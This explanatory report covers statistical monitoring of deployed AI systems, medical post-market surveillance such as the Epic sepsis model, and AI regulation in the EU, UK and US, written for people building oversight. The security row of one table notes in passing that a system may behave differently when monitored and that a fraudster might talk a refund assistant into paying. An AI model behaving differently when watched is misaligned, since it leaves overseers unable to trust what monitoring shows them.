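*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same pattern for a more general method, whose expected delay varies inversely with the size of the harmful increase. The figure of 116,000 is so high partly because the auditor bet on the wrong rate. If she had bet on 0.15 per cent, she would have needed about 42,500 outcomes. If the true rate is below about 0.144 per cent, her original bet loses money on average, and she may never raise an alarm even though the rate has increased. She can protect herself by staking half a euro on each alternative and adding up the results. The combined bet is still fair, and if the rate is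 0.2 per cent, she needs at most about 1,800 extra outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that she knows the baseline rate exactly, that staff label every outcome correctly, and that the outcomes are independent and come from a random sample of conversations. Repeated conversations with one confused customer would make her wealth grow too fast.

Above all, the change has to be present from the start. Suppose the auditor begins monitoring while the rate is 0.1 per cent, and it doubles only after 30,000 labelled outcomes. By then she will typically have about a hundredth of a cent left. She will need about 35,700 more outcomes to reach 100 euros, three times as many as if the rate had been high from the start. At 50 outcomes a day, that takes almost two years. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero, which amounts to topping up her wealth to one euro whenever it drops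 below that. The top-ups make the bet unfair, so CUSUM can't keep the lifetime chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent. It can limit how often false alarms occur, which is the more useful guarantee for an assistant that may operate for years before anything changes.

### Confidence sequences and harmful change

The auditor can use the same bets to estimate the violation rate as well as to raise an alarm. Suppose she bets separately against every candidate rate and permanently rejects a candidate once her wealth from betting against it reaches 20 euros. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever rejects the true rate is at most 5 per cent. The candidates that remain after each outcome form a range, and the series of ranges is called a *confidence sequence*. With at least 95 per cent probability, every range in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95 per cent interval has that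 guarantee only for a single, planned look.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to detect changes that make results worse, instead of all changes. A monitor that responds to any difference in customers' messages would raise an alarm whenever the retailer launched an advertising campaign, even if the assistant served the new customers just as well. In their method, the user chooses a loss, such as the error rate, and a tolerance ε. One calculation gives an upper bound U on the loss in the original conditions. Another gives a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss in use, which stays valid at every look. The alarm goes off when

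Lₜ > U + ε

If each of the two bounds has a 0.5 per cent chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. The method works for any loss with a fixed maximum, however the conditions of use change. But someone still has to supply correct labels, either immediately or after a delay.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted images in batches of 50. They set the alarm for a 10-point increase in the error rate and repeated the test 50 times for each distortion. Only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently pushed the system past its tolerance.

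These error rates are much higher than the retailer's. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions, uncertainty about the original error rate added about 2.5 percentage points to the upper bound. A margin that large would hide a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The method also allows an absolute limit, such as 0.15 per cent, which removes the need to estimate the original rate.

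Averaging over the whole period of use also delays the alarm. If the assistant has 100,000 labelled outcomes at a rate of 0.1 per cent before the rate doubles, its running average won't reach 0.15 per cent until another 100,000 have arrived. The retailer could restart the calculation regularly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough version that starts a new test at every outcome and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. Like CUSUM, this version controls the average time between false alarms.

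### Adapting to changes in the inputs

Prinster and colleagues try to detect harmful changes without waiting for the average loss to rise. Their system, WATCH, compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on earlier ones. The result is a *p-value*, roughly the share of cases on which the error was at least as large. If conditions haven't changed, p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. WATCH bets that they will not, multiplying its wealth by

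h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε at −1, an unusually large error multiplies the wealth by up to 1.5 and an unusually small one by as little as 0.5. The average is 1 if nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality applies.

A second monitor checks only the inputs. When it detects a new mix of cases, WATCH reweights the old cases to match, so that a mild change won't cause an alarm. If the main monitor raises an alarm anyway, the inputs may have moved too far from the old cases for reweighting to work, as might happen when the retailer enters a new country. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the input monitor has detected no change, the likely cause is concept shift, a change in the right answers, which a new returns law might bring about.

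In one test, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a set of medical-spending records without making the model's predictions less reliable. An unweighted version of the betting test raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. They also created harmful concept shifts in three datasets and compared WATCH's average detection delay over 200 runs with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent.

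| Dataset | WATCH: cases until alarm | Tracking the loss: cases until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast on every dataset. The unweighted betting test was about equally fast, so the reweighting helps by preventing unnecessary alarms. WATCH is fast partly because it tests a broader claim, which lets it respond to a changed pattern of errors before anyone could establish that the loss has increased. The researchers argue that concept shifts are generally harmful, but a retailer would want to check whether this one was harmful before switching off the assistant.

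WATCH's guarantee also requires more assumptions than the simple bet on violations. Its estimate of how the inputs have changed must be accurate, and the probability of each new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred, but not on their order. Customers who react to the most recent refusals might violate this second condition. The first four versions of the paper omitted it. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the correction doesn't affect the experiments. Those experiments used small neural networks on tables and images, with correct answers available for every case, so they don't show how quickly WATCH would detect a fault in a language model.

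### Monitoring with few labels

Labels are usually scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas with prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct a model's judgements of many cases. At each step, the researchers had one correctly labelled case and 15 others labelled by another model. They could change how much they relied on that model as they went, provided that each change used only earlier data. The limit on false alarms holds even if the labelling model is poor, but a poor model saves less time.

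Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions. From step 200 they introduced questions too difficult for it, and by step 280 its average error since the start had passed the permitted level. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using human labels alone. The best version of the method, with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, raised it at about step 450. In a test on images, the combined method took 760 steps to raise the alarm, compared with 800 using human labels alone. A method with no human labels raised no alarm in the period studied.

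These savings are useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, far above the 1 per cent in the refund example. In a separate check on the question-answering task, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15 per cent target throughout. The errors being monitored were also much more common than wrongful refunds. For rare violations, the retailer's automated judge increased the value of its human labels by only about 15 per cent. A similar gain would shorten the 240-day delay to about 210 days. Priye and colleagues' monitor, which also had few labels, usually missed a small change in outcomes.

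Some monitors use no labels. Mougan Navarro proposes tracking *explanation shift*, a change in how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. An engineer can calculate this before anyone acts on a prediction. If a lending model starts to rely on postcode much more than it did in testing, someone should probably investigate. Like other signals that use no labels, explanation shift can miss a change in the law, so it is best used to decide which cases people should label first.

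### Watching many groups at once

Suppose the retailer divides its conversations into 40 equal groups, one for each combination of ten request types and four countries. If the violation rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent in only one group, the overall rate rises to about 0.12 per cent, which is too low for the auditor's bet on 0.2 per cent to make money.

If she starts a separate bet with one euro for each of the 40 groups and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100 euros, the chance of at least one false alarm may be as high as 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). To keep that chance at 1 per cent, she can start each bet with a fortieth of a euro and raise an alarm when their combined value reaches 100 euros. This works even if the groups' outcomes are related, because the average of fair bets is also fair.

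One group's wealth then has to grow by a factor of at most 4,000 instead of 100. The number of outcomes needed depends on the logarithm of that factor, which rises only from 4.6 to 8.3. Detecting a doubled rate in one group therefore takes up to about 21,400 outcomes from that group, less than twice as many as before. Dividing the labels among the groups delays detection much more. A service that labels 10,000 outcomes a day has 250 for each group and would need up to 86 days, while the retailer, with 50 labels a day, would need up to 47 years.

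The monitor would take about three years to detect a rise to 1 per cent in one group, which is still too slow. The retailer might therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as customers who send photographs, and label more of their conversations. It could also use complaints to choose groups, provided that it starts a new bet on new data for each one. A bet that included the complaints that led the retailer to choose the group would not be fair.

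### Alarms within a single conversation

All these monitors estimate a rate over many conversations, so they can't prevent the violation that triggers the alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies alarms that could stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. A second model, called a verifier, scores the safety of the text at each step, and the alarm goes off when the score first falls below a threshold λ.

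The developer sets λ using labelled examples. If n of them are safe, and the threshold would have caused false alarms on a share r of these, one rule is to choose the largest λ that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] · r + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 999 safe examples and an ε of 1 per cent, the developer can accept at most nine false alarms. The limit applies to each safe conversation on average, so a retailer with 100,000 conversations a month should expect up to about 1,000 false alarms. The auditor's 1 per cent, by contrast, covers the whole life of her monitor.

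Schirmer and colleagues compared this threshold with more elaborate betting-based monitors. When the threshold caught a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, it stopped it after about half the steps. The betting-based monitors caught more wrong solutions but took longer, and one of them exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset when they used a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80 per cent when they used a general-purpose verifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm.

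The guarantee requires the labelled examples to come from the same distribution as the conversations being monitored. If customers start writing in a new dialect, the verifier may misclassify their conversations, and the false-alarm rate may rise with no guaranteed limit. A developer would therefore need a slower monitor that uses fresh human labels to check whether the threshold still works.

### Checking whether a verified model still fits

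A mathematical proof that a system is safe can also stop applying. In formal verification, engineers model a system and its surroundings as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, then calculate the probability that the system meets a requirement. The result holds only if the probabilities in the model are right. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check them while the system is in use. The paper uses "alignment" to mean the match between the model and reality, not agreement with human values.

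At each step, the model predicts the next state and the monitor scores the prediction against what happens. The monitor can use the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the result. Suppose the model predicts that after a request the assistant will pay with probability 0.7, ask for a photograph with probability 0.2 and refuse with probability 0.1. If it pays, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If it refuses, the score is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9² = 1.34. Henzinger and colleagues put a confidence sequence around the average score, so the user can check it at any time.

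Even a perfect model would average 0.46 in this example, because the outcome is uncertain. This makes a single score hard to interpret, so the researchers also offer a monitor that compares two models. A third version lets the user give more weight to the transitions on which a safety proof depends. In one example, the verified model gives a 90 per cent probability of staying safe, but the true probability is zero because the system can leave a state that the model treats as permanent. An average over every transition could give this error very little weight.

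The method requires the monitor to observe every state and the score to have fixed limits, but it doesn't assume that the system's behaviour stays constant. It measures how well the model has predicted events so far and gives no guarantee about the future. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight small benchmark models with simulated data. When they badly distorted a model's probabilities, the monitor usually identified the better of two models within about 80 observations. When they added mild noise, the monitor failed to distinguish the noisy model from the true one within 1,000 steps in three of the eight cases. They tested the weighted version on two toy examples, and none of the experiments involved a deployed AI system.

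An auditor could apply the same idea to Duffey's simulation, whose result depends on an assumed 2 per cent hazard of breakdown per step. If the true hazard is 3 per cent, an auditor betting on 3 per cent with a 1 per cent false-alarm limit would need to observe about 2,100 steps in the normal state to detect the error. That is manageable if someone can observe each breakdown.

### Tracing a change to its cause

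An alarm doesn't reveal what went wrong. CENTRY, the framework proposed by Banerjee and Raju, tries to attribute risk to a system's data, hardware or model. It predicts the next interaction between the system and its surroundings, measures how surprising the real one is, and infers which hidden changes might explain the difference. It then updates its beliefs and may restrict a component, for example by withdrawing a dataset. Banerjee and Raju write the total risk as

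R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

but present this as a practical way of allocating risk, without claiming that the three parts are independent or that behaviour alone can identify them.

They prove that attribution is possible if each component leaves a distinguishable trace in what the monitor observes. In the simplest case, the traces don't overlap and only one component has changed. The number of independent observations that suffices to tell two possible causes apart, with a chance of error of at most δ, is then

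N = (8 / IΔ²) · ln(7/δ)

where Δ is the size of the change and I measures how much one observation reveals about it. If the trace is as large as the random noise in one observation, so that IΔ² is 1, then 40 observations are enough for a 5 per cent chance of error. If the trace is a tenth as large, the number rises to about 4,000.

The condition about traces is hard to meet because CENTRY monitors only what the system receives and what it does. When Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025, answers got worse, and someone who saw only those answers could easily have blamed the model instead of the servers. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the effects of data, hardware and model may be impossible to separate in practice. They suggest training CENTRY on a database of past failures with known causes, which someone would first have to compile.

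The link between CENTRY's risk ratings and actual harm needs evidence too. According to one theorem, the chance that the true risk exceeds its limit is at most the chance that the rating exceeds its own limit plus the chance that the true risk is too high while the rating looks acceptable. The second chance can be estimated only by comparing ratings with outcomes, which again requires labels. Banerjee and Raju support the framework with proofs and an illustrative example, and don't list a trial on a deployed system among their contributions. Until someone runs one, an engineer who gets an alarm would do better to test the possible causes directly by sending the same requests to the old and new versions of the model, or to two groups of servers, and comparing the results.

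## What has monitoring after approval achieved in medicine?

Medicine has the longest record of what monitoring after approval can achieve. Regulators license a medicine based on trials that often include only a few thousand patients, then keep collecting evidence for as long as doctors prescribe it. They have begun to treat medical AI similarly, although the record there is much shorter.

### Drug and vaccine safety

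Most drug-safety monitoring starts with *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. Like incident reports about AI, these reports can reveal an unexpected harm but not its rate, because regulators don't know how many people took the medicine or how many cases went unreported.

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield in August 1998, and the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect. By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15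 reports of intussusception.

About 51 in 100,000 infants develop the condition each year without the vaccine. In the week after 1.5 million doses, doctors would expect 1,500,000 × 0.00051 × 7/365, or about 15 cases, by chance, so the number of reports alone could not show that the vaccine was causing the condition. But most of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose, and doctors had probably reported only some of the cases that occurred. In July 1999, less than eleven months after approval, US health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Controlled studies estimated the added risk at roughly one case in 10,000 infants.

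At that rate, the trials would have produced only about one extra case. Because monitoring had found this harm, companies tested the next two rotavirus vaccines more strictly before approval, in trials of more than 60,000 infants each.

Health records can show how many people received a product, which spontaneous reports don't. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of US health-care organisations, analysts can count cases of a suspected reaction among newly vaccinated people each week and compare the total with the number expected. They use sequential tests to limit the false alarms that repeated checks would otherwise produce. This works for conditions that doctors diagnose and record, but someone has to choose which conditions to count.

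### The Epic sepsis model

Spontaneous reporting works poorly for some AI failures. For example, a model may fail to warn a doctor of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The doctor then sees nothing unusual to report. Researchers can find such failures only by comparing the model's scores with the records of all patients, including those without an alert.

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The FDA had not authorised the model, so its history is evidence about monitoring after release, but not about how well a regulator follows up its own approvals.

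Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. They used AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest, on which guessing would give 0.5. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

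The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations that involved sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 per cent of the total, but only 12 per cent of those alerted hospitalisations involved sepsis. Doctors had often already recognised the illness, and only 183 of the patients the model correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts on about 38 patients to find one whose treatment was late.

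Much of the gap between the two AUROCs came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which clinicians often place because they already suspect an infection. It could therefore score well on Epic's test partly by detecting what doctors already knew. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

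One hospital's result might also have been unusual. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model produced AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### The replacement and its alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It triggered the alerts while the old version ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

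| Evaluation | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 | – | – |
| Version 2, four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

In the 2026 study, the researchers chose the sensitivities themselves by setting the alert threshold at each site to catch 60 per cent of cases. The comparison between the third and fifth rows is good evidence that the new version is better. This time, Epic's own figures were also close to those of the outside researchers.

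Hospitals still differed widely around the average. A threshold of 14 caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, while at Emory Healthcare the threshold that did so was 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. The developer also advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching about 42 per cent of all cases there.

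The number of alerts remained high. Staff would have to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Outside measurement exposed the first version's weakness, and Epic's redesign addressed the methods that researchers had criticised. But the 2021 study came three years after the model's release, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, according to Epic. Monitoring can reveal a fault without giving anyone the authority or the incentive to remove the product. There is evidence that version 2 predicts better, but neither study measured whether the alerts reduced deaths.

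### When a correct warning looks wrong

Predictions can change the outcomes they predict, an effect called *performativity*. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Of those 100, 50 would develop sepsis without early treatment, and 18 of the other 900 will develop it. If nobody acts on the alerts, the model flags 50 of the 68 cases, a sensitivity of 74 per cent, and half of its warnings are correct.

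Now suppose doctors treat everyone the model flags and prevent 40 of the 50 sepsis cases among them. The records will then show 10 cases among the flagged patients and 18 among the rest. The model's predictions are the same, but its measured sensitivity falls to 36 per cent and only a tenth of its warnings look correct. A monitor that tracked either figure would raise an alarm, even though successful treatment caused the drop.

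*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls these treatments "confounding medical interventions" because they change the labels used to judge the model. Retraining the model on these records without accounting for the treatment can make the problem worse, because the new version may learn that patients with these symptoms are at low risk and stop flagging them.

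Performativity can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a case only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, causing a doubtful case to count as sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this might have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out the effect, because alerts could also have prevented some cases.

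One remedy is to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, such as no antibiotics for the next six hours. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes methods for this, preferably using data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers must adjust for why some patients were treated and others were not, and the records may not include all the reasons. Running a model silently avoids the feedback problem because nobody acts on its scores. But the hospitals in the 2026 study already relied on sepsis alerts for clinical care, so the researchers could not silence both versions.

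Monitoring is also difficult when outcomes take months to appear. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng and colleagues (2022) suggest monitoring a substitute outcome that can be observed sooner. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, a hospital could measure how well the model's scores predict survival at 5 days. The hospital would have results 25 days earlier, but could miss a fault that affects only patients who die after day 5.

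A medical model can become less accurate even when its predictions don't affect the outcomes it predicts. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that patients grow older, treatments improve and hospitals change how they measure things. They argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, though developers seldom state one. The model then needs an update, which the approval may not cover.

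### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's answer is to let the manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports that the FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024.

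For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it each year on a hospital's recent patients. The new version might have to catch at least 60 per cent of cases in records not used in training, with no more false alerts than before and no worse results for older patients. If it failed, the hospital would keep the old version. Approval under such a plan covers a range of future versions, provided that each passes the agreed tests.

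The plan is only useful if its limits are clear. In February 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asked regulators, clinicians and developers to test such plans on three real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not agency policy, records broad agreement that a plan should not cover changes that raise a device's risk class. Extending a device from adults to children would probably require reassessment too. Participants also thought that a manufacturer should not use a plan for any change whose effects it can't adequately monitor, but nobody had defined how much monitoring is enough.

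They were particularly concerned that small changes could accumulate. If a plan allows each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, a device that starts at 80 per cent sensitivity could fall to 70 per cent after ten updates, even though each one passed its test. Comparing every update with the version the regulator originally approved would prevent this. It would not determine when a series of changes to the screen layout, the data and the model has produced a new device.

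One of the products was a National Health Service tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Its developer can describe its own planned changes in advance in a change plan, but the plan can't control updates that the developer doesn't know about. Participants warned that the underlying model might change without clear notice.

### The regulators' position in late 2026

The FDA already approves change plans, but its approach to measuring performance in use is less settled. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observed that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The agency asked hospitals and manufacturers which measures they use, what prompts a closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines, with comments due by 1 December 2025. The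 request proposed no change in policy, and its questions are basic enough to suggest that the field had no agreed method.

Proposals in the United Kingdom go further. An independent commission set up by the MHRA recommended monitoring devices continuously throughout their working life instead of approving them once, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also proposed authorising new models in stages, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would first be used under close supervision, then receive fuller authorisation once it had performed well. Patients could look up a device's safety record, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers.

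In its response, published on 6 October 2026, the government accepted all 44 recommendations. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) explains that this did not immediately change the law. Legislation and guidance are still to come, and UK device law did not yet formally provide for change plans when the MHRA held its workshop. The commission's consultation of more than 12,000 people is good evidence that the public wants continuing oversight, but not that hospitals can carry it out. Jennifer Dixon, whose Health Foundation supplied research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to do so.

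In the European Union, the 2017 Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance after sale. The AI Act leaves some room for approving changes in advance, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, EU and US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI into real-world use during 2026. He expects patients and developers to benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

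### Lessons for general-purpose systems

A company that deploys a general-purpose model can copy several of these practices. The retailer could measure its assistant's errors itself instead of relying on the supplier's figures, and judge replies against the returns policy rather than by whether staff corrected them. When it installs a new version, it could have the old one draft replies that customers don't see, much as the hospitals ran the old sepsis model silently. The comparison would be most reliable for the first reply in each conversation, because the customer's later messages would respond to the new version, and the old version's replies might have prompted different ones.

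Performativity also occurs outside medicine. If a chatbot recognises that someone is considering suicide and persuades them to call a crisis line, the harm may never happen. A reviewer who looked only at later outcomes might conclude that the chatbot had raised a false alarm. To judge the case fairly, she would need to assess the danger from what the person had written at the time.

Other parts of the medical system depend on knowing who used a product, for what purpose and with what result. The officials who investigated RotaShield knew the date of each dose, were looking for a condition that surgeons could identify, and could compare the cases with a known background rate. Psychological dependence on a chatbot has no clear date of onset, and its background rate is uncertain. People may use several chatbots for years, and no medical record connects their conversations with what happens to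 them later.

Change plans also depend on a defined *intended purpose*. Participants in the MHRA's workshop found it hard to decide what counted as a new population when a device was meant for "all patients". A retailer could set limits for a refund assistant, for example by allowing a higher refund ceiling after 10,000 conversations with fewer than a stated number of errors. The developer of an assistant that people use for programming, legal questions and grief would have to write a separate plan, with its own tests, for each use.

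## Who must monitor AI systems, and can a certificate be kept current?

The Michigan researchers could check the sepsis model because their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' records. With most AI systems, different parties hold different parts of the evidence. If the retailer rents its assistant's language model from a supplier, the supplier sees the messages that pass through its servers, but not whether a refund reached anyone's account. The retailer sees refunds and disputes, but may not know when the supplier changes the model. A customer knows that the assistant refused her, but not whether it refused 200 others. A regulator sees the complaints it receives and whatever the companies send.

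If wrongful refusals double, the retailer may notice but be unable to find the cause. The supplier may know that a server was faulty but not that anyone lost money. Rao and colleagues, whose NIST report defined monitoring, describe the same gap for developers of general-purpose models, who don't know how people use their models in other companies' products unless those companies monitor the use and share what they find. The law can prevent this sharing, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent.

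### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into six categories of monitoring, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way. The table applies each category to the refund assistant and gives one difficulty from the report.

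| Category | A question about the refund assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still apply the returns policy correctly? | Correct labels are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Does the payment tool respond reliably? | Logs are scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | Do customers understand why it refused them? | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
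| Security | Can a fraudster talk it into paying? | A system may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer law in each country? | Rules vary by place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Do many small errors fall on one group? | No single case may reveal the harm |

Some barriers affected every category. Participants lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how, and some did not know how to respond when a monitor found an anomaly. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, so nobody can simply add their counts together. Employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers can't see. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve a study of real users, even one exempt from full ethical review.

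Participants also described weak incentives for monitoring. Companies compete to release products quickly, much of the relevant information is proprietary, and customers may not pay extra for monitoring. Several participants said that comprehensive monitoring was expensive, particularly for AI agents that work on long tasks.

The report is good evidence that practitioners encounter these problems, but not of how common each one is. The quotations come from notes of what anonymous participants said, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest researchers may have neglected the subject, though the difference could also reflect who attended.

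### The European Union's duties

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A refund assistant would probably not be one, but a model that a bank uses to score loan applicants would be. The company that supplies the model, called the provider, must put it through a conformity assessment before release and again after a substantial modification. Between assessments, the provider must monitor the model.

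According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

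The provider will often need the bank's help, because the bank knows which borrowers repaid. Under Article 72, data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system, and Article 26 of the Act gives deployers duties of their own. But the provider's duty to monitor does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. If police use a system to assess suspects, its provider may therefore have little evidence about some of the system's most serious mistakes.

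Article 72 doesn't specify how many cases to check, how to choose them or how large a decline should prompt action. A template for the monitoring plan was supposed to settle some of this. The original text, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page, required the European Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with the template and a list of what the plan had to include. A 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced the binding act with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, 19 months after the original deadline.

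The Omnibus also delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The monitoring template is therefore due three months before the first providers need it.

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and the late establishment of national frameworks for conformity assessment, both of which certification depends on. The late standards also hold up monitoring, since a provider can't easily measure continuing compliance with requirements that nobody has yet turned into tests. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed linking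 the start date to the readiness of the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. Fixed dates help companies plan, but the requirements could apply before the standards are finished.

Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. Openlayer, which sells monitoring software, gives the deadlines as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the impact is widespread. Under the Omnibus, providers report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority if the Office has exclusive responsibility for the system, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. When it proposed the Omnibus, the European Commission also promised further guidance, including on how to report serious incidents.

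The Omnibus contains another duty that depends on what happens after release. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. According to the preamble, safeguards should correct misuse that people observe or report, including new ways around existing protections. A provider that runs its system through a website might therefore have to keep track of methods of misuse. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, because a company has less control over a model once anyone can download it.

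### Audits under American state law

Illinois enacted an audit requirement on 7 July 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Under the act, developers of the most advanced AI models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three states' rules the beginnings of a de facto national standard for transparency.

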